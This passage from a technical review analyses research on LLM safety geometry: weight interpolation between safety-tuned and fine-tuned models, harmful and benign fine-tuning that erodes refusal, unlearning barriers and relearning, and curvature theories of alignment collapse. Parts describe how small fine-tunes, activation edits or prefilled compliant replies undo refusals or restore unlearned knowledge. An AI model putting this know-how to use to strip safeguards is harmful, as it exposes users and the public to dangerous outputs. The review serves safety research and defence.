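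Capability also begins to fail if the extrapolation goes too far. If the pretrained model is at λ = 0 and the safety-tuned model at λ = 1, extending the whole of ΔW by α = 1.25 gives λ = 2.25, where the model produced meaningless text. At λ = 2 it still worked, but its helpfulness score fell from 2.08 to 1.60 on a scale of 1 to 5. Extending only the six largest pieces of ΔW by α = 1.25 reduced the score to 1.79, and the model sometimes answered harmful requests with a bare "No". Since the researchers counted only the most harmful replies as successful attacks, an incoherent model would have looked safe. Incoherence is unlikely to explain the Dolly result, because after that fine-tuning the model with LoX was slightly more helpful than the one without it.

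### Harmful fine-tuning does not retrace safety training

*AsFT* measured the cosine between the weight change from harmful fine-tuning and the safety-tuned-minus-pretrained difference in Llama 2 7B. After fine-tuning on between 10 and 500 harmful examples, the cosine averaged 0.0006. It would be close to −1 if harmful fine-tuning undid safety training by moving the weights back towards the pretrained model. The harmfully fine-tuned model B therefore lies off the line between the pretrained model and A, which makes blends of pretrained and chat models, like those that Peng and colleagues tested, a poor substitute for blends of A and B.

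The paper plots harmfulness around the safety-tuned model along both directions. The model still refused after large moves along the safety-tuned-minus-pretrained direction, but stopped refusing after small moves in the harmful direction. Based on this, the paper claims that the basin is narrow and that orthogonal movement is dangerous.

Orthogonality can be only a small part of the explanation, because random directions are also nearly orthogonal to the safety difference, yet the basins along them are wide. *AsFT* reports that the harmful direction is closer to orthogonal than chance, based on random directions with an average cosine of 0.0085. But independent noise on seven billion weights should give a typical cosine of about 0.00001, so the paper's random directions cannot be such noise unless it computed the cosines over much smaller pieces of the model.

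The defence in *AsFT* adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + c‖ΔW_⊥‖²

where ΔW_⊥ is the part of the update that is orthogonal to the safety difference, and c sets the strength of the penalty. In tests with 1,000 training examples, of which up to 20 percent were harmful, the average share of harmful answers fell from 21.5 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.1 percent. Task accuracy was almost unchanged, at 83.8 percent compared with 83.3. Safe LoRA had 6.8 percent harmful answers and 81.0 percent accuracy.

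A cosine of 0.0006 means that more than 99.9999 percent of the squared length of a harmful update is orthogonal to the safety difference. If that difference were treated as a single direction, the penalty would be almost identical to a penalty on the total distance from A. *AsFT* applies its formula to whole matrices, which can let more of an update through, but Safe LoRA uses the same projection formula, and both have the same problem with square matrices. The good results may therefore come mainly from keeping the model close to A.

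One of Hsu and colleagues' checks also suggests this. They built V once from the pretrained model and once from a harmfully fine-tuned model, and the filtered models were almost equally safe. *AsFT* found that those two weight differences are nearly orthogonal. If the filter mainly shrinks the update, two unrelated directions should work equally well. But the matrices may also overlap in a way that a single cosine doesn't capture.

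### Refusal mixed with other abilities

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested directly whether these weight differences contain a part specific to safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights, they took the difference between the safety-tuned and pretrained weights and found its largest directions, much as Perin and colleagues had. They then fine-tuned the safety-tuned model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in those directions.

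The directions captured equal shares of the harmful change and the mathematical one, and no more than random directions did. Directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful change. But the part they captured improved mathematics more than an equally large part in random directions, and it also made the harmful model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the largest directions are those in which the model is sensitive to any training.

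They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples and then deleting the part of the change that lay in the largest directions, the supposed safety directions. Mathematics scores fell faster than when they deleted random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. The results were similar when they replaced the general safety-tuned model with one they had trained only on harmless answers.

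This result is compatible with Perin and colleagues' finding that six pieces of the weight difference restore refusal, because a few directions can be enough to produce refusal even if they also serve other functions. The result is evidence against defences that assume deleting a fixed set of directions can block the harmful part of an update. It leaves open whether refusal is separable in some way that straight directions in the weights cannot describe.

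Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, moved whole parts of a safety-tuned model into its counterpart without safety training. Their larger test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-tuned RealSafe-R1 7B refused and its counterpart answered. Moving all the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, made the counterpart refuse 8 of the requests, while moving all the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, made it refuse 61.

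Zong and colleagues then moved the feed-forward layers over from the safer model in blocks of four, choosing at each step the block that added the most refusals. The refusal counts were, in order, 13, 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and 61, so adding the last block made the combined model slightly less safe. On a set of 30 requests, the same step reduced refusals from 24 to 19. Refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches they ran on smaller sets, across two pairs of models.

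These transplants can be seen as interpolation in which each block i has its own λᵢ, equal to 0 or 1. Ordinary interpolation changes all the λᵢ together and follows a straight line between the models, while the transplants follow a path with corners. In the larger test, the number of requests that the model failed to refuse fell to 36 along this path and then rose to 39. It must end at 0 once every weight has moved, because of how the researchers chose the requests. Refusal error therefore rises slightly at one point on the path between a model without safety training and one with it. This doesn't imply a rise on the straight line, where no blend has some blocks entirely from one model and the rest from the other.

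The drop is also weak evidence that the blocks interact. Even if their effects were additive, one block could make refusal more likely on some requests and less likely on others. Choosing the best block at each step also tends to produce a peak that is partly due to luck, and three requests out of 100 is a small difference. The transplants give stronger evidence that refusal comes with side effects. Of 100 harmless requests that the safety-tuned model wrongly refused and the other model answered, the model with all the feed-forward layers transplanted refused 33.

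### Capability between Instruct and Thinking models

If safety is mixed with other abilities, moving between A and B could disturb those abilities. Blends of two modern post-trained models suggest that the disturbance need not be large. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* interpolated between "Instruct" models, which answer quickly, and "Thinking" models, which write out long reasoning first. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks, with the quicker model at λ = 0. The 7B pair consists of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the quicker model, and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen.

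| Pair | λ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.4 | 81.0 | 85.3 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 34.6 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 66.2 | 67.3 |

No blend did worse on average than the quicker model, and in the 4B pair the blend at 0.7 did better than both originals. Like the scores Chen and colleagues measured, these accuracies are evidence against a severe barrier but not against a modest rise in loss.

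The paper itself infers linear mode connectivity from the fact that the two models' weights have a cosine above 0.99 in every layer. That is much weaker evidence than the accuracies. Two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by

√(2(1 − 0.99)) ≈ 0.14

of their length, or 14 percent, and a change of that size can ruin a model if it goes in a bad direction. The cosine measures how far apart the models are, and only tests of the blends can reveal what lies between them.

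Learning to reason at length presumably takes far more training than the 10 to 100 examples that are enough to remove refusal. If capability survives at weights between two models that differ by that much, a broad capability barrier between A and a briefly fine-tuned B is unlikely.

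## Unlearned models: measured barriers between models trained to forget

Scores from merged and edited models make a broad capability barrier unlikely, but they don't give the height of any barrier. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, report heights in a related setting. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The forget set holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds what the model should keep. A simple method called GradDiff trains the model to minimise

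L(retain set) − L(forget set)

so that the loss stays low on one set and rises on the other.

For language models, Cheng and Amiri used three benchmarks. TOFU tests whether a model forgets invented authors, MUSE uses news articles and books, and WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, in this case cybersecurity.

### Why two losses matter at once

A path between two unlearned models θ₁ and θ₂ is useful only if every model on it still knows the retain set and still doesn't know the forget set. Cheng and Amiri therefore set two conditions for a path φ(t), where t runs from 0 to 1:

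L(retain; φ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(retain; θ₁) + tL(retain; θ₂)

L(forget; φ(t)) ≥ (1 − t)L(forget; θ₁) + tL(forget; θ₂)

A barrier is a rise in loss on the data to keep or a drop in loss on the data to forget. The second condition is needed because both models started from the same original. A path from θ₁ back to the original and then to θ₂ might preserve general knowledge throughout, but the forgotten material would return in the middle.

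The forget condition is also harder to meet than the retain condition. If blending two models' weights also blends their scores, as the earlier approximation for short fine-tunes implies, the blend's loss lies on or below the chord. This satisfies the retain condition, but the forget condition requires the opposite.

Suppose two models have been trained to forget the correct answer to a question that also has two wrong answers, X and Y. One model gives X a score of 6, the other gives Y a score of 6, and both give the remaining answers 0. Each model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.25 percent, for a loss of 6.0. The halfway blend gives X and Y a score of 3 each, which raises the correct answer's probability to 2.4 percent and lowers the loss to 3.7.

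This may partly explain why Cheng and Amiri found smooth curves more easily on the retain set. They suggest another reason, that the retain set is much larger and gives training a steadier signal.

### The trained curve

Besides straight lines, they used the quadratic curve from Zhao and colleagues' robustness experiments, in which a third set of weights, θ₁₂, determines how the path bends. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for training it. At each step, the program picks a random t, computes the loss of the model at that point on the path, and adjusts only θ₁₂, leaving the two ends fixed. Since θ₁₂ has a weight of one half at the midpoint and almost none near the ends, training can bend the middle of the path much more than the rest. Garipov and colleagues found an error of up to 90 percent at the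 centre of the straight line between two image classifiers trained from different random weights, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The error was nearly constant along the trained curves between such networks.

The search for a curve can fail even when one exists. When Cheng and Amiri tested Bad Teaching, an unlearning method for classifiers, the straight line was smooth, but training didn't find a meaningful curve. A straight line is a quadratic curve with θ₁₂ halfway between the ends, so training missed a path that was already known to work.

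They evaluated 16 evenly spaced points on each path, citing earlier work by Qin and colleagues on fine-tuned language models. If the 16 include both ends, neighboring points are about 0.067 apart.

### Barrier heights

Cheng and Amiri's maximum barrier is how far the peak along the path between two models rises above the worse endpoint. Their mean barrier is the average excess above that endpoint, counting anything below it as zero. They computed both from benchmark scores on the forget set, not from losses, and averaged over the scores, so the tables don't directly test the two conditions on loss. They give no unit, but most of these scores run from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as percentages, so a value such as 18.1 makes sense only as percentage points.

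The formula also counts every rise as a deterioration. A higher score is better for TOFU's "forget quality", so that score has to be reversed first. Cheng and Amiri don't say whether they reversed it, or whether they measured the barrier heights along straight lines or trained curves.

| Weights in model | Max, 1% to forget | Max, 5% to forget | Max, 10% to forget | Mean, 1% to forget | Mean, 5% to forget | Mean, 10% to forget |
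|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 18.1 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 9.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 8 billion | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Peaks were lower for larger models, over a range of one to eight billion weights, and for larger forget sets. Comparing a peak's maximum with the mean along the path gives a rough idea of its width. For the smallest model and the 5 percent forget set, a triangular peak with the measured maximum and mean would cover about 22 percent of the path, or around three of the 16 points.

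Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning worked worse where the curves were smoother, so the lower barriers are less encouraging than they look. Two models that have barely forgotten anything are both still close to the original, and their forget-set scores are already so bad that a blend can't do much worse. In the extreme case, two untouched copies of the original model have a barrier of exactly zero. Excessive damage can also lower the barrier, since blends of two models that no longer answer anything may also answer nothing. On MUSE, NPO (negative preference optimization, which trains a model away from the answers to be forgotten) gave smooth curves between models that had forgotten well, while GradDiff gave some smooth curves between models that had not.

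The measured barriers give mixed support to the proposal that smoothness could measure how easy something is to forget. Cheng and Amiri found a maximum barrier of 18.5 for a forget set chosen to be hard and 10.3 for an easy one, which supports the proposal. But they also describe unlearning as harder for larger models and larger forget sets, which had the lowest barriers.

A second comparison varied how the two endpoints were trained. Curriculum learning presents the examples in a chosen order, and second-order optimization uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

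| Endpoints | Mean barrier | Max barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary, different random seeds | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Both curriculum | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both second-order | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One curriculum, one ordinary | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| One first-order, one second-order | 1.8 | 8.1 |

Cheng and Amiri conclude that the mixed pairs probably lie in different, disconnected basins. These pairs do have higher peaks than matched pairs, but a peak of 8.8 is a weak basis for calling two models disconnected when the scaling results contain a peak of 18.1. In their introduction, they even write that models unlearned with different optimizations tend to end up in the same basin. In the first version of the paper, Cheng and Amiri (2025) judged that curriculum and ordinary training probably reach roughly the same region, and found more pronounced barriers on TOFU when both endpoints were second-order. In the later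 version's table, barriers are lowest when both endpoints are second-order. The two versions cover different methods and benchmarks, so the effect of the training procedure may well depend on both.

### Models in one basin that behave differently

Cheng and Amiri used MUSE to test RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to the forget set. They found a curve along which the model's scores hardly changed for reciting the forgotten news articles, answering questions about them, and answering questions about the retained articles. But privacy leakage, which measures whether someone could tell from the model that particular texts were in its training data, swung between +100 and −100, where zero is best. A curve that is flat on some scores therefore doesn't show that the model's other behaviour stays the same.

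Linearly connected models can also differ in tamper resistance. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, unlearned hazardous knowledge from a 7B model, once with the full forget set and once with a random 1, 5 or 10 percent of it. Unlearning scores stayed almost constant along the straight line between the two resulting models, and the researchers take this as strong evidence of a shared basin. But when they fine-tuned such models on 600 ordinary examples, the forgotten biology knowledge sometimes returned faster and more fully in the models unlearned with the small subset.

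### From the original model to the unlearned one

The straight line from an original model to its unlearned copy is closer to the refusal case, because its two ends differ in the behaviour being studied. Cheng and Amiri found that the model stayed much like the original along a long stretch of this line, and that strong forgetting set in only near particular points. This pattern is a plateau followed by a drop, as in the plots around Llama 2. Their condition on the forget set would misclassify it as a barrier. The forget loss starts low and ends high, so if it rises late, it lies below the straight line between its endpoint values and meets the condition even if it never falls.

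Shi and Wang (2025), in *MCU*, trained a curve between an image classifier and an unlearned version of it, with an objective that rewarded both forgetting and retained accuracy along the whole path. The best models were still always in the last quarter of the path, near the unlearned end.

Different kinds of forgetting also appeared at different points along Cheng and Amiri's lines. On MUSE, the ability to recite the text declined before the ability to answer questions about it. On TOFU, overlap with the original wording fell earlier and more smoothly than forget quality improved. Cheng and Amiri describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later.

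The scores themselves could produce part of this order. Forget quality is a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, and a p-value can jump while the model changes gradually. Pal and colleagues avoided TOFU partly because the p-value distinguishes poorly between methods once it exceeds 0.1. The MUSE result doesn't have this problem, but one early mistake can spoil the rest of a long recitation, while a short answer may still come out right. The points on the line are also blends, not stages of training, so their order may not match the order in which training removed things.

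### Whether a barrier keeps knowledge from coming back

Cheng and Amiri also interpolated linearly between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set. For most unlearning methods, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly between the two models, even when both had similar general performance; NPO was the exception. They infer that most methods forget by a different mechanism from retraining. Lubana and colleagues' conjecture only partly supports this inference, because it concerns barriers in loss rather than forgetting scores. It also doesn't imply that NPO shares retraining's mechanism because its scores change smoothly.

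Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested whether such barriers predict resistance to relearning, meaning fine-tuning that restores the forgotten material. They trained small classifiers to forget unusual images. With several methods, accuracy on those images fell to about 50 percent, then returned to nearly 100 percent after fine-tuning only on the retain set, which excludes them. A model retrained from scratch stayed at about 50 percent. They found a high barrier between the original and retrained models, but none between the original and a model unlearned with SCRUB, one of the easily reversed methods.

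That result suggested barriers could work as a defence, so Siddiqui and colleagues built one deliberately. They raised the loss at the midpoint between the original model and the one they were unlearning, much as Lubana and colleagues had done to remove a planted cue. This produced a larger barrier than other methods did and made the model somewhat more resistant to relearning. But two methods that moved the weights further from the original gave more resistance. One added noise, and the other directly rewarded distance. A barrier blocks the straight path back to the original weights, but relearning can succeed without returning to them.

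Greater distance from the original model does not reliably protect against relearning either. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared 30 unlearned language models and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between this distance and the amount of knowledge that relearning recovered. The correlation weakened to −0.10 when they left out the models made with their own method. It was much stronger, at −0.78, for a score that is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

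The reason lies in the gradient. In a linear layer, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the input that reaches it:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ

where xⱼ is the input and δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's i-th output. If an input is silent on the attacker's data, fine-tuning can't change the weights attached to it. This protection weakens when the attacker also has examples from the forget set, since these make the input active again. For a 3B Llama model unlearned with RMU, a score for how much forgotten text could be extracted was 0.054. It rose to 0.123 after fine-tuning on retained data, and to 0.755 after fine-tuning on retained and forgotten data together.

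Cheng and Amiri's own relearning test used the milder kind of data, generic Wikipedia text. They averaged the weights of three models on a curve with those of its two endpoints, then fine-tuned the result on this text. The averaged model regained much less of the forgotten cybersecurity knowledge than models unlearned with NPO alone, which they attribute to a smoother loss landscape. The result is promising, but harmful fine-tuning uses examples of the behaviour that the safeguard is meant to prevent, and the speed of relearning also depends on the learning rate. Averaging also lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions from 24.1 to 21.5 percent, but this drop means little because both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

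### Suppression and removal

Refusal training mostly suppresses an answer that the model can still give, whereas unlearning aims to remove the knowledge behind it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places weakened knowledge between these two and treats true forgetting as an open challenge. If the knowledge were gone, an attacker's fine-tuning examples would have to supply it again. Any resistance that comes from missing knowledge would not carry over to models trained to refuse, because they still have the knowledge and fine-tuning only has to get them to use it.

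The two safeguards are more alike in practice than their aims suggest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a test on a model that had unlearned facts about an invented author. When asked for the author's name, the model had trouble producing the usual answer sentence. When given that sentence up to the name, it filled in the name correctly, with a leakage score of 0.9. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports reversing unlearning by changing the model's internal activations, without further training. According to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), a few steps of fine-tuning can remove either safeguard.

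The barrier heights carry over less well. Most of the curves join two models that have forgotten, so their counterpart is a path between two safety-tuned models, like those Jain and colleagues connected. A peak of 8.8 on such a curve does not estimate the barrier between a safety-tuned model and its harmfully fine-tuned copy. A closer match would be the line from an unlearned model to the same model after relearning, which Cheng and Amiri did not measure. Even there, a barrier might arise because relearning has to rebuild lost knowledge. Harmful fine-tuning does not have to do this unless the developer has also removed the knowledge or kept it out by filtering the pretraining data.

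## Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Farn and colleagues' models complied with more harmful requests after training on coding or medical dialogue. This is harder to explain than the effect of harmful fine-tuning, where the examples directly reward compliance. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the proposed explanations into those about the model and those about the data. In the model, safety training may affect only the first few tokens of a reply, or only a small share of the weights. In the data, the fine-tuning examples may, for example, resemble those used in safety training.

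Random changes to the weights usually leave refusal intact, even when the changes are large. Training on mathematics can weaken refusal although it seems unrelated, so something must be moving the weights in a particular direction, out of the safe region.

### Measuring sensitivity with the Fisher matrix

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the probabilities a model gives to its replies. For a prompt x it is

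F = E[∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ]

where π(y|x) is the probability of reply y, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the average runs over the replies the model itself would give. Averaging F over safety prompts shows which directions matter for refusal. Suppose that the model's replies to these prompts already match the refusals the developer wanted. Refusal loss is then at its minimum, and a small move Δ raises it by about

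½ΔᵀFΔ

so F plays the part of the Hessian. Each eigenvector of F is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, refusal is sensitive to only a few directions.

A region can be sharply curved and still look wide under random noise if few of its directions are sensitive. If d of the n directions are sensitive, a random move has on average a share d/n of its squared length in them, or about 3 in 10 million for d = 1,000 and n = 3 billion. If the curvature is equal in all the sensitive directions and zero elsewhere, a move within those directions raises refusal loss about 3 million times as much as a random move of the same length. Because the rise grows with the square of the distance, the random move would have to be about 1,700 times as long to raise the loss equally. The value of d is only illustrative,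 but the calculation is consistent with the gap that Chen and colleagues found between random and worst-case directions.

### How curvature could bend the path

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that ordinary fine-tuning starts out nearly at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curves into them. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the safety-tuned model, and H the Hessian of that loss. With very small steps, the weights after training time t have moved by

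θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

The first term moves the weights along a straight line, and the second bends their path, because Hg describes how the gradient changes along that line. If g has no component in the sensitive directions but Hg does, the weights drift into those directions by a distance proportional to t². Refusal loss grows with the square of this distance, so it grows as t⁴.

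An invented model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a − κab and the refusal loss ½λb², with both weights starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss has no slope in b at the start, so training at first increases only a. Once a is positive, though, increasing b also lowers the fine-tuning loss. For short times a ≈ t and b ≈ ½κt², so the refusal loss is

½λb² ≈ ⅛λκ²t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies this leading term by 16. A tenth of the way through training, only a ten-thousandth of the final rise has happened. Plotted against training time, refusal loss would stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply, without crossing a barrier, while the fine-tuning loss fell throughout. Attack success would change even more abruptly because it has a threshold.

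The general version replaces λκ² with γ², where γ is the size of Hg's component in the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature. Springer and colleagues' alignment instability condition requires that refusal depend on a few sharply curved directions, that g start nearly orthogonal to them, and that γ not be negligible.

### How much the theorem proves

Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of alignment is "structurally inevitable" under their condition is too strong as a description of real fine-tuning. They did not measure γ, so it is unknown whether their models and datasets meet the condition. The theorem also covers only a short initial stretch of training, and a small rise in refusal loss over that stretch might not change any of the model's replies.

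Even if the condition holds, the fourth-power growth may be hard to observe. A real gradient will have some small component ε in the sensitive directions, which moves the weights in those directions by a distance proportional to t. While this movement dominates, doubling the training time multiplies the rise in refusal loss by 4 rather than 16. In the theorem's bound, the bend exceeds this movement only after t = 2ε/γ, or later still in the appendix's version if the sensitive directions are very sharp. The fourth-power law therefore appears only if the bend comes to dominate while the expansion is still accurate, which may never happen.

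The proof also has a gap. Replacing refusal loss with ½ΔᵀFΔ leaves an error of the order of the distance cubed. Since the weights move a distance proportional to t, the error is of order t³, which at t = 0.01 is a hundred times t⁴ if the coefficients are similar. The error appears in the proof but is later omitted, and including it could make the lower bound negative for short times. The gap can be partly repaired if the starting direction has no effect on the probabilities of refusals. The t³ term must then vanish, because a loss at its minimum can't fall on either side. But other terms of order t⁴ remain, and they could offset the t⁴ term in the law, so the fourth-power rise is a plausible approximation that still lacks a general proof.

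The law also does not fit some of the evidence well. Springer and colleagues use it to explain rapid collapse, but t⁴ grows more slowly than t or t² early in training, so the law predicts a delay followed by a steep decline. They also cite an earlier experiment in which refusal dropped sharply within five gradient steps. A gradient that points into the sensitive directions from the start would explain that drop at least as well.

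### Seven datasets and an overlap score

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by changing all the weights. One of the datasets, "Selected Alpaca", consists of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. A language model then rated each fine-tuned model's answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

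| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
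| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama scored 1.10, compared with 1.11 for the model before fine-tuning. Training on the same 100 mathematics problems barely changed Llama's score under LoRA but raised Qwen's to 3.63. In these results, fine-tuning on harmless data often made models more harmful, but the effect depended heavily on the model and the training method.

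Springer and colleagues also checked whether the damage followed the sensitive directions. For each weight matrix, they used a random projection to compress the change from fine-tuning into a list v of 4,096 numbers. They then computed an overlap score, vᵀFv, which is the earlier formula for the rise in refusal loss without the factor of one half. When they trained all the weights, the score was clearly higher for harmful answers and for bad medical or financial advice than for the harmless datasets. It was not clearly higher for selected Alpaca, although that data raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. They describe the overlap of harmless data as substantially lower, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's harmfulness of 3.42 after full training on mathematics.

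With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which a Fisher matrix from the original model does not describe well. Many people fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA, so this is a serious limitation for a warning score.

The experiment supports the idea that some directions are more dangerous than others, but it does not test the bend. The overlap score uses the finished change in the weights, and it would be high whether the path curved into the sensitive directions or headed there from the first step. A direct test would record refusal loss at several early steps and see whether doubling the training time multiplies the rise by about 4 or about 16. Springer and colleagues describe the curvature analysis as computationally prohibitive, but Hg itself needs only two gradients:

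Hg ≈ [∇L(θ + hg) − ∇L(θ)] / h

where L is the fine-tuning loss and h is a small number. Projecting the result onto the sensitive directions takes more work, but the same compression could reduce it.

Their evidence for a small number of sensitive directions is that the eigenvalues of F, estimated from 100 safe replies, fall steeply. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because if each reply supplies one gradient, the estimated matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the model. A comparison with another ability is more informative.

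### Flat in the middle, steeper further out

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in a model that had not yet been safety-trained. It estimated one Fisher matrix from refusals and another from answers to science questions, measuring the top 64 eigenvalues in each block of weights. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1 percent of the measured total for refusals and 27.1 percent for science. Refusal was more concentrated, but both abilities depended mostly on a small number of directions.

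Their next result complicates the idea of a sharp region, because safety training lowered the largest refusal eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers, leaving the model in a flatter region than before. The researchers then fine-tuned the safety-tuned model on 100 harmless examples. The curvature kept falling in the middle layers, but in one weight matrix of the last layer it rose 11.2 times, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. Across their experiments, 100 harmless examples raised attack success to as much as 85.7 percent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent.

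Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages refusal by sharpening the last layers, but the sharpening could instead be a symptom of the damage. Suppose a model either refuses, with probability p, or complies. The gradient of log p with respect to the gap between the refusal and compliance scores is 1 − p. Their Fisher matrix uses fixed refusals as its targets, so it shrinks with (1 − p)². Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes refusal look a hundred times flatter, while the gap, log[p/(1 − p)], only grows from 2.2 to 4.6. If the gap shrinks at a steady rate as the weights move, they only have to move about twice as far before compliance becomes more likely than refusal.

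Conversely, by the same arithmetic, a model that becomes less sure of its refusals will show higher curvature, whatever the cause. This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why curvature rises in the last layer and falls in the middle ones. But it partly reconciles the two papers. The region can be flat at the safety-tuned model and steep further out, in which case a Fisher matrix measured at the safety-tuned model will underestimate the effect of moving further away.

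To see what remained of refusal after the fine-tune, Guo and colleagues also translated each layer's activity into scores for possible next words. The score for refusing still rose through the network, but the score for complying rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved attack success without changing the weights, and a few safety examples restored refusal. Fine-tuning had apparently left most of the refusal mechanism in place and changed which response the model gave. This favours the account in which a model can lose refusal with little rebuilding, and so gives little reason to expect a capability barrier.

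Subsets of harmless examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with those of safety training did about as much harm as low-conflict and random subsets. This challenges one popular explanation, that harmless examples do damage when their gradients conflict in this way. LoRA and an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss limited the damage with small datasets but helped less with large ones.

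### Restoring refusal with a small step

In their work on curvature-aware restoration, Bach and colleagues also argue that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the safety structure largely in place. They mapped the loss surface around one Llama model, and in three models they measured the loss on individual harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. The losses before and after correlated at 0.85 to 0.99, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For code, medical questions and other ordinary data, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

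A high correlation means that the instructions kept nearly the same order, from most to least predictable. If every harmful text had become more likely by the same factor, the correlation would be exactly 1, even in a model that no longer refused anything. The average loss on harmful content did fall in all three models, for example from 8.54 to 8.09 in the Llama model.

The repair that Bach and colleagues built on this finding is better evidence. They looked for a change to the weights that would raise the loss on harmful content while raising the loss on ordinary task data by no more than about 0.1. The direction they used is

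H_task⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

where H_task is the Hessian of the task loss. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step in directions where the task loss curves steeply and lengthens it where the task loss is flat. An exact inverse would be far too large to compute, so they approximated it from a short history of gradients, and within the LoRA weights only. Three rounds of this were enough.

The repair reduced Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful responses from 25.5 to 3.0 percent after a LoRA fine-tune, and from 42.0 to 10.5 percent after a full one. In Qwen2.5 7B, it also raised VISAGE, Peng and colleagues' measure of the safety basin's average depth, from 21.1 to 56.1. However, when given the first few words of a compliant reply, the repaired Llama model continued harmfully 63.0 percent of the time, down from 78.4 percent before the repair but still above the original model's 47.4 percent.

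The loss on the LoRA models' fine-tuning task rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 across the three model families. A refusing model therefore lay close to each weakened one, with little capability lost. A large barrier of capability loss between them is unlikely, although the researchers did not measure the loss within each step. All these models had lost their refusals through fine-tuning on ordinary data. Like the safety vectors, the repair helps only people who want refusal back.

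Bach and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler ways of raising the loss on harmful content, the unlearning method GradDiff and gradient ascent, which follows the slope of that loss upwards. The science column gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Loss on harmful content | Harmful responses (%) | Science accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 8.8 | 25.5 | 51.8 |
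| Gradient ascent | 25.9 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| GradDiff, best safety setting | 44.0 | 22.0 | 20.2 |
| Curvature-aware repair | 15.5 | 3.0 | 53.3 |

The method with the smallest rise in loss produced by far the most refusals. A model can have a very high loss on harmful text because it no longer writes sensible text. So a peak in this loss between two models would not mean that the models near the peak refuse.

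### Harmless examples that train against refusal

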